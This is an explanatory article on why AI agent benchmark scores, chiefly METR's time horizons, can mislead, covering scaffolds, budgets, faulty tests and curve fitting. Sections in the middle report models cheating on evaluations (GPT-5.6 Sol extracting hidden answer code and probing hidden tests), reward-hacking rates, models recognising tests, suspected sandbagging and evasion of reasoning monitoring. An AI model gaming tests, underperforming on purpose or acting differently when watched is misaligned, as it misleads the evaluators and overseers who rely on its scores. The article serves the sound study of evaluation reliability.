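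All seven models worked in Claude Code, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average score of 0.739. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, which may have favored its model, so the researchers ran three of the models again in other scaffolds. GPT-5.5 gained 0.019 on average in OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 0.055 in its developer's own scaffold. The gains were nearly as large in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold not owned by any model developer. Opus 4.7 still came first of the three in every setting. Each model's best score in three attempts barely changed with the scaffold, so the gains came mainly from having fewer bad runs.

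The experiment does not establish that rankings hold across scaffolds, because its three models were too far apart for small gains to change their order. The researchers ran GLM-5.2 only in Claude Code, where it averaged about 0.68, against 0.663 for GPT-5.5. Moving GPT-5.5 to Codex would bring the two level. The experiment also never ran Opus 4.7 in OpenAI's scaffold, where Claude 4.5 Opus did worst on AgencyBench.

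The two experiments used different models and different tasks, so nobody can be certain why their results differ. Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar scaffolds. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode may also be more alike than the AgencyBench scaffolds are. Either way, a gap of a few points between two companies' models is weak evidence that one model is better unless the gap appears in more than one scaffold. Fitting the scaffold to the model, as METR does, is sensible for estimating what each model can do, but it makes small differences between companies' models harder to interpret.

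### What a budget buys

The number of attempts also affects a comparison. Suppose one model succeeds on 50% of its attempts at a task and another on 80%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If each gets three attempts and only the best one counts, the first succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% and the second with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the gap shrinks to about 12 points. The gap also shrank in the August experiment, where the strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on their average attempt but 0.122 apart on their best of three.

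Extra chances can also produce a gap between models that would otherwise score the same. On AgencyBench, a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed. When the agent could receive this feedback at most once, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both passed 28.1% of the time. When it could receive feedback twice, GPT-5.2 passed 53.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro passed 37.5%.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to test agents from different developers with the same software and report cost alongside accuracy. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. In most of their comparisons, a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy. Similarly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little.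 Its run without reasoning was also its most expensive, perhaps because a confused player makes many useless moves and each one adds to the cost.

A model that scores lower on a single run can still be the better choice once cost is considered. In the August experiment, an average run cost $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $16.50 with GPT-5.5. Three GPT-5.5 runs therefore cost about $50, and the best of three scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.739 for a single Opus run. This only works on tasks like these, where the user can run a program to find out which attempt was best. The researchers calculated these costs at full price for text that the models read repeatedly. Providers often discount such text, so the actual bills would have been lower.

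No way of making budgets equal is neutral. The same number of tokens costs more with one company than another, and prices change. The same number of hours favours models that run on faster computers, and METR declines to publish how long agents take on its tasks because the time varies so much by provider. A limit in dollars is closest to what a user cares about, but a company could improve its result by cutting its prices. The best solution is to publish scores at several budgets, as ARC Prize did for Astra, but this is expensive. The twelve results in the table above cost about $360,000 in total. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

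### When the test itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that a correct solution gets a passing score, but this is not always true. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The remaining problems may contain faults too, but probably fewer, because OpenAI had picked out the problems that caused trouble.

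If a faulty test rejects every possible answer, all models lose the same point and their order stays the same. Other faulty tests can change the order. Suppose a problem asks for a function to read dates, and a hidden test requires the function to be called "parse_iso", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. A model that writes good code will fail unless it happens to choose that name. A model that saw the original solution during training has an unfair advantage here, and the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems.

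The faults affect the ranking of the best models most. These models solve nearly all of the easy problems, so their scores differ mostly because of the hard ones, where OpenAI found the faults. Two models with scores of 78% and 82% are only 20 problems apart, a quarter of the number of faulty problems in the audit. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

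METR's repairs during an evaluation guard against this only if someone notices the fault. A task that every model fails may be broken or very hard, and the score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the runs to find out which it is.

### What a comparable result must state

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both of its harnesses beside the results. *Beyond Final Scores* goes further and gives version numbers, such as 2.1.152 for Claude Code, since companies update these products constantly. The experiments above suggest that a reader can't compare two models' scores without knowing at least the following about each:

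- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date of the test
- the scaffold and its version, including the tools it provides, what it lets the model remember, and which tasks the testers used to adjust it
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and whether any runs hit them
- the number of attempts at each task, whether the score is the average or the best, and how much feedback the agent received along the way
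- the version of the task suite, with any tasks that the testers repaired or left out
- who or what graded the work, and which scores people changed on review
- the average cost of a run and the prices behind it

The best-known result in this section is GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games in September 2026. The model ran at high reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817.

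## Cheating, leaked tasks and models that recognise a test

A score can misrepresent a model's ability even when the test report includes all of these conditions. The model may have exploited the scoring, trained on the tasks or close copies of them, recognised the test and changed its behaviour, or deliberately done badly.

### Three ways to count cheating

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested on Time Horizon 1.1 before OpenAI released it. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in ReAct, one of its general-purpose scaffolds. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

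METR normally counts such runs as failures. For Sol it also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or accepted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, on the first line, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. On the last line, Sol can complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, which would put it far ahead of every other model.

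Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people about 20 hours. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those runs (four out of seven), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, the model succeeds less than half the time, so its 50% time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. Under the other two, it succeeds more than half the time, so its horizon must be longer than 20 hours, but METR has few longer tasks to measure it with.

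Each rule has advantages. Counting cheating as failure matches what users want, since someone who asks for a working program has no use for a trick that only passes the scoring software. METR also applied this rule to earlier models, which keeps the series consistent. But under this rule, a model that cheated on a task it could have done gets the same score as one that could not do the task.

The argument for discarding runs in which the model cheated is that they don't show whether it could have succeeded without cheating. Discarding them would work well if cheating were spread evenly over the tasks. In Sol's case, it left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been particularly informative, which is why the interval extends from less than two working days to more than five working years. Discarding runs can also make a model look more capable than it is if it cheats mainly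 on tasks it would otherwise fail, because those failures are left out of the results.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest option to defend. Finding a flaw in a test environment does take skill, and that skill matters to anyone worried about what an agent might do in a badly secured computer system. But it has little to do with task length. Extracting an answer from a hidden file may be no harder on a 30-hour task than on a one-hour task, so human completion time no longer measures difficulty.

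If METR caught all the cheating, the first and last rules give lower and upper bounds on the estimate it would have got from a model that couldn't cheat. The first assumes that Sol would have failed all of those runs without cheating, and the last assumes it would have succeeded in them all. But the range is too wide to be much use, and its upper end is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR considers its suite unreliable. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

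METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess the risk from one model, but using the same judgement as a new point on the trend line would be circular, because the trend is part of the evidence for it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

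### Cheating rates depend on the test

METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester who adds a clearer warning or repairs a task might change a model's time horizon without changing what the model can do. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because they were easy to exploit, but Sol found further weaknesses within five months.

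The published rate also includes only detected cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to find suspicious runs. If none of these methods flags a run that involved cheating, it stays in the data as an ordinary success.

Models from different companies differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a startup that tests the security of AI models, measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios of its own, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*:

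| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With differences this large, the scoring rule could decide which company appears to be ahead. If Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated as often on METR's tasks, counting cheating as failure would hide much of whatever ability it has but would barely lower Astra's score.

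Astra's 0.8% may mean that OpenAI has fixed the problem since Sol, but Gray Swan used different tasks from METR's, and a low rate can also mean that the cheating has become harder to see. METR wrote in its report on Sol that it was somewhat reassured because the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught it. This suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

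### Leaked tasks and training towards a suite

Leaked tasks can also make a score too high. If the solution to a task is on the internet, a model may have learned it in training, as OpenAI found with some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model can then recall the answer instead of working it out. Unpublished tasks can leak too, because every test involves sending the task to the computers that run the model. If the model's developer stores the request, the task could end up in the training data for its next model.

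METR's private tasks, which outside hosts are not allowed to store, protect well against memorised answers but much less well against a developer who knows roughly what the tasks are like.

*How to game the METR plot*, which the LessWrong user shash42 published in December 2025, argues that developers could raise their models' results in METR's series by training on similar tasks. An appendix to the HCAST paper lists the tasks by length and gives the topic of each. Many of those lasting one and a half to three and a half hours are machine learning projects or "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. A developer could generate thousands of similar exercises, or buy them from a data supplier, and train a model on them without seeing METR's own. The original suite had so few tasks of about this length that one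 or two more successes would raise the model's time horizon considerably.

The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and argues that companies don't need to. They want models that are good at programming and machine learning because customers pay for them, and OpenAI has said that it trains its Codex models for such skills. METR's tasks measure the skills that developers are working hardest on, so progress on them may be faster than elsewhere.

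The effect can also go the other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours. There were only about six of these longer tasks, mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If this guess is right, a safety decision shortened the measured horizon of Anthropic's best model, and the gain from later training on security tasks would have looked like a jump in general ability.

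The usual reply, made by one commenter under the post, is that the trend doesn't depend on these few tasks, because it covers six years and other datasets also show exponential growth. METR has found similar exponential trends outside its original domains, although the horizons there differ in length. This is a good answer to the claim that developers have produced the whole trend by training for METR's suite, but it is less convincing about the recent pace. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for METR's time horizon tasks. Any suite with automatic scoring will therefore tend to consist of the kinds of work on which models improve fastest.

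Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to this view. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setup. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change. It also says that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

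Unlike memorising answers, this kind of training makes the model better at the work, so its score on METR's tasks may be accurate. But it may not have improved as much at other work, such as choosing a research direction. Keeping tasks hidden doesn't solve this problem, which requires a wider range of tasks, including some that developers haven't trained for and that people have to score.

### Models that recognise a test

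Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR's tasks probably make this easy because they are self-contained, with precise instructions and a clear standard of success, whereas real work usually has an unclear goal and a history that the person doing it is expected to know. METR saw substantial evaluation awareness in Sol, which reasoned about its test environment.

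Researchers mainly measure test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, followed one experimental training run with OpenAI in 2025 and found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. This is only one run, but it shows awareness changing as a single model is trained, so differences between models or companies can't explain the increase.

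Newer models seem to have continued in this direction. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Zvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing so. If that is true, counts of written remarks would understate awareness, and a model could become more aware while its count stayed the same. The count could also rise without any increase in awareness, for example because a model writes down more of its thoughts.

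Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model acts differently as a result. In a test of ability, this could make the score too high or too low. The model might check its work more carefully than it would for a user, which would make the score too high as a guide to ordinary use. It might also look for the scoring program in order to cheat, or hold back and score below its ability. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

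### Deliberate underperformance

Holding back is the hardest of these problems to establish. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no unprompted case among models released up to October 2025. The most suggestive case since then comes from Zvi's reading of the biology tests in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, and its tests for the most dangerous level of ability showed only small progress. But Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. A second evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

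Zvi's best explanation is that Astra recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well on them, consciously or not. He also sees possible signs of sandbagging in the results from SecureBio and the UK institute. This is one commentator's inference from published scores, and more ordinary explanations could produce much the same results. The evaluators used different tests, and OpenAI had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A refusal lowers a score on a biology test even if the model isn't trying to mislead.

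Evaluators can look for sandbagging in several ways, none of them conclusive:

- They can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is choosing to do badly. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which makes this possible. It works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and according to the system card GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.
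- They can compare the score with results on related tests. A model that writes excellent programs but fails simple programming questions in a test of dangerous abilities deserves a closer look. However, models' abilities are uneven anyway, so an odd result is common and usually innocent.
- They can train the model briefly on examples of the task. If its score leaps after a handful of examples, it may have had the ability all along, though it may also have learned quickly or misunderstood the format at first.

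Nobody knows how often these methods miss a real case. To measure that, researchers need models whose true ability they know, which in practice means models they have told or trained to underperform. A model that underperformed on its own might leave quite different traces. Similarly, METR says that an outside test before release cannot rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

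Sandbagging is probably a smaller problem than cheating for METR's time horizon at present. Sol tried hard to get high scores, which is the opposite of sandbagging. Sandbagging is a greater concern in tests of dangerous abilities, where a model might recognise that a high score would lead to restrictions.

### How a changing error produces a false trend

Any of these errors makes the score from a single test wrong. An error matters less in a series of tests if it changes every model's score by the same proportion, because the doubling time stays the same, as it would with a uniform bias in the human timings.

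In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times behind METR's chart to test how errors in them would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test the effect of a bias that changes with task difficulty, which could change the doubling time. Such a bias would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

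Errors on the models' side are likely to be of this more harmful kind, because they change from one generation to the next. GPT-3, which scored zero on HCAST, was hardly going to find a flaw in the scoring. Suppose the true horizon doubles every *D* months, and the ratio of measured to true horizon goes from *b*₀ to *b*₁ over *T* months. The doubling time between the first and last measurement will then appear to be

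$$D' = \frac{T}{T/D + \log_2(b_1/b_0)}$$

If the true doubling time is four months, horizons double three times in a year. If measured horizons are accurate at the start of that year but twice their true length at the end, the apparent doubling time is 12 / (3 + 1) = 3 months. If they are instead half their true length at the end, it is 12 / (3 − 1) = 6 months. Over six years, the same twofold exaggeration would only reduce the apparent doubling time to about 3.8 months. These errors therefore affect claims that progress has recently sped up or slowed down much more than they affect the long-run trend.

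The direction depends on which error is growing:

| What increases from one generation to the next | Effect on the measured trend |
|---|---|
| Cheating that testers detect and count as failure | Too slow, if the model could have done some of the tasks properly |
| Cheating that testers miss or count as success | Too fast |
| Memorised answers | Too fast |
| Training on similar tasks | Accurate for the suite, too fast as a guide to other work |
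| Evaluation awareness | Either way, depending on how the model responds |
| Sandbagging | Too slow |

These effects could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. METR's highest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times its lowest. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months, and it comes entirely from how METR treats one kind of behaviour.

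An error that shrinks can also mislead. If a developer's next model had the same ability as Sol but almost never cheated, some of the runs that METR had counted as failures would become legitimate successes, and the horizon would rise. The chart would appear to show a gain in capability, although the developer had only made the model follow the rules.

Leaving out doubtful results doesn't solve the problem either. By early September 2026, METR had not added Sol to its page of time horizons. If the models that are hardest to measure are also among the most capable, the chart will be missing some of the points that matter most to the recent trend. It would be better to publish each model's detected cheating rate and its horizon under all three rules, as METR did for Sol, so that readers could see whether the error was changing along with the score.

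## From task results to a time horizon

After METR decides which runs count as successes, it has a record of passes and failures for each model and a human completion time for each task. Models pass most short tasks and fail most long ones, but their success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The same model may fail a task that takes people five minutes and pass one that takes them four hours. METR therefore fits a curve to each model's results and reads the time horizon off the curve.

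### The formula

The curve comes from logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's version as

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2(t)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds and *t* is the human completion time in minutes. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Its natural logarithm is the log-odds. The other two numbers describe the model: α is its log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

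At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero. The right-hand side must then be zero too, which gives the 50% time horizon:

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. A 30-minute task is a quarter of the horizon, or two halvings, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. That gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of success. An eight-hour task is four times the horizon, or two doublings, so the chance falls to 23%.

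The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds equal log 4, or about 1.39. Each halving of the task length adds 0.6 to them, so this takes 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings, and 120 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 24 minutes.

METR fits α and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. The fit does not use release dates, so this step does not force horizons to grow exponentially over time.

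### Common misreadings

A time horizon is not how long an agent runs. The invented model might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. The horizon is also not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way before giving the correct definition. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper by Kwa and colleagues, yet it completed several tasks of more than four hours. A model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. According to the formula, the invented model would fail about 6% of five-minute tasks.

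METR also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do any job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs, unlike its tasks, involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can judge. Horizons vary even between kinds of computer work. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time horizon on METR's chart therefore can't be converted into a share of jobs.

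### Why 80% horizons are so much shorter

METR publishes an 80% horizon alongside the 50% one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. It concludes that Opus 4.5's advantage is mainly on longer tasks.

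This may be true, but the formula can produce the same pattern by itself. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. It is about 5 when β is 0.6 and about 11 when β is 0.4. Compare the invented model, here called A, with a model B that has a flatter curve:

| | Model A (β = 0.6) | Model B (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, 10-minute task | 90% | 86% |
| Predicted success, 30-minute task | 77% | 77% |
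| Predicted success, 2-hour task | 50% | 60% |
| Predicted success, 8-hour task | 23% | 40% |
| 50% horizon | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 22 minutes |

B has twice the 50% horizon of A but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. This could happen if B's developer took A and improved it only on very long tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't rise at the long end and stay exactly where it was at the short end. It becomes flatter, and the predictions for short tasks fall even if the model is as good at them as before. METR acknowledges that better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon for this reason, and says that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates.

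### Weights and confidence intervals

In the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family contains between 1 and 20 similar tasks. A model that solves one crossword will probably solve others, so 16 crosswords provide less evidence than 16 unrelated tasks. In a family of 16, each task counts for a quarter, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating all tasks equally and treating all families equally. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

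The choice of tasks matters much more. METR estimates its effect with the bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new suites by resampling the existing one. A computer draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks in each family and the runs of each task. It fits the curve to the resulting data to estimate a horizon, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these estimates, leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5%.

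The intervals are wide. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper who also wrote METR's note on limitations, says he has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. According to METR, the larger suite lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all models face the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. But small differences still mean little, and Kwa sees no point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

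The bootstrap treats the human completion times as exact, although they vary a great deal. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the confidence intervals became 14% wider, a modest change given how wide they already were. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old method penalized steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularization, can prevent extreme values when fitting limited data, but this one made every curve flatter than the data justified.

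A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model's results clearly show 77% success on 30-minute tasks but leave the slope less certain. With β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 120 minutes, as before. With β = 0.5, the curve falls more gradually and the horizon is 158 minutes. A flatter curve shortens the horizon of a weak model, because most of the tasks are longer than its horizon and the curve must be extended towards shorter tasks to reach 50%.

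The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had therefore made recent progress look slightly too fast. The overall effect is small, because a 20% reduction equals less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

Later that month, Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a note for METR (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. These are the main effects on recent models:

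| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Included in the confidence intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Errors in human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly anywhere from 0 to 50% |

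The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail trivial tasks. According to the formula, the hypothetical model should fail a three-second task less than once in 800 attempts. Real models fail such tasks more often than predicted. The fitting method heavily penalises confident but wrong predictions, so a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

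Barry showed this with Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours after the correction. Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered that horizon to 9 hours, even though the model's record had only improved, because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

In the note, Barry tests 11 alternatives to METR's standard curve by repeatedly leaving one family of tasks out of the fit and checking how well each curve predicts a model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. If the slope, β, is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and publishing both adds nothing to a comparison between models. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would then be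 poor evidence that it had failed to improve on shorter tasks.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, and without those tasks the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from leaving out four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.5 had passed at most half the time and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

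Errors in human completion times are harder to assess. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. To estimate the horizons without these errors, Barry added more random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The range in the table is wide because extrapolating beyond the data is uncertain.

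Most of these alternatives leave the horizons within the published confidence intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger problem than the choice of statistical method. But nearly all the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so averaging over them would give lower figures than METR's. Adjusting for the failed human attempts, which Barry did not do, would raise the horizons. It is therefore unclear whether the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is too high or too low.

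### Estimating difficulty from the models' results

All of METR's fits assume that each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with item response theory, a family of methods widely used in educational testing. These methods estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. If only the strongest students answer a question correctly, the method rates it as difficult, and nobody has to decide this in advance. The simplest version, called a Rasch model, looks much like METR's formula:

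$$\log\left(\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$$

Here α*ⱼ* is the ability of model *j*, and θ*ᵢ* is the difficulty of task *i*. METR in effect sets θ*ᵢ* equal to the logarithm of the human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate it using a curve that converts human time into typical difficulty, with adjustments for the task's family and for the task itself. The curve is the same for all models. It can bend but can't fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average.

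They fitted this to the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and tested it on families they had held out. On all 12 of their measures, it predicted successes and failures better than METR's formula with a shared slope. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The reason is the flat stretch described earlier, between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. Elsewhere the conversion curve is close to METR's straight line. Horizons grow very fast across a flat stretch. Suppose two-minute tasks have a difficulty of 10, 30-minute tasks 11 and five-hour tasks 15, and that a model has an even chance of completing tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. When the model's ability rises from 10 to 11, its horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes,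 a factor of 15. To extend its horizon from 30 minutes to five hours, a factor of only 10, its ability has to rise four times as much, from 11 to 15.

Equal jumps on METR's chart can therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models. The best models of 2026 are well past the flat stretch, so it can't explain their recent gains.

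Longer tasks could bring another flat or unusually steep stretch, which a straight-line fit would not reveal. This is a practical concern for METR's November 2026 update because its tasks are much longer. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

#### Repeated runs mostly agree

METR's standard fit treats each run as independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, under this assumption, a model's runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The observed rate is 83%.

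A 50% horizon is therefore an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task of that length may be far from 50%. If a model had exactly a 50% chance on every two-hour task, six runs on one of them would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But GPT-5's runs all had the same result on about two thirds of the tasks near its two-hour horizon. Its 50% mostly reflected a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't, and the time humans needed did not distinguish them.

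For the same reason, running a model more often on the same tasks adds little information, so more precise horizons require more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives less weight to repeated runs. METR's bootstrap also partly accounts for the agreement, because it draws whole tasks and families as well as single runs.

#### Ability scores without the conversion into time

The method also gives each model an ability score, α*ⱼ*, which Nguyen and Fithian can plot without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's time horizons almost exactly, with an *R*² of 0.996 (a perfect match would be 1). They match METR's time horizons more closely than the method's new time horizons do.

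This fit still used human time to help estimate the difficulties, so the scores are not wholly independent of human time. But Nguyen and Fithian also tried estimating ability and difficulty first and adding human time afterwards, and this version predicted results nearly as well.

The match supports using METR's chart to compare models, because it means the chart closely tracks an ability that can be estimated from the pattern of successes and failures. But the match can't show that the hours on the vertical axis are right, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the rescaling to fit METR's horizons. They argue that if the true relationship between human time and difficulty is curved, METR's numbers should not be called time horizons at all, though they may still be good measures of ability.

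### Reliability above 50%

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos in May 2026, many people took it as a sign that AI could now do 16-hour tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He added that Mythos had come close to exhausting METR's tasks only at the 50% level and still had plenty of room for improvement at 80%.

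METR agrees that a 50% horizon is not enough to justify delegating work to a model. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa says that tasks where failure has serious consequences and results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The threshold is lower for work that someone can check quickly. A programmer who can discard a bad result after a minute may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that sends an agent's work straight to customers probably can't use it.

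GPT-5 passed some two-hour tasks in all six runs, but that doesn't answer Marcus. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time, so six successes are far too few to distinguish 90% from 99%. A user also doesn't know beforehand which tasks the model will pass.

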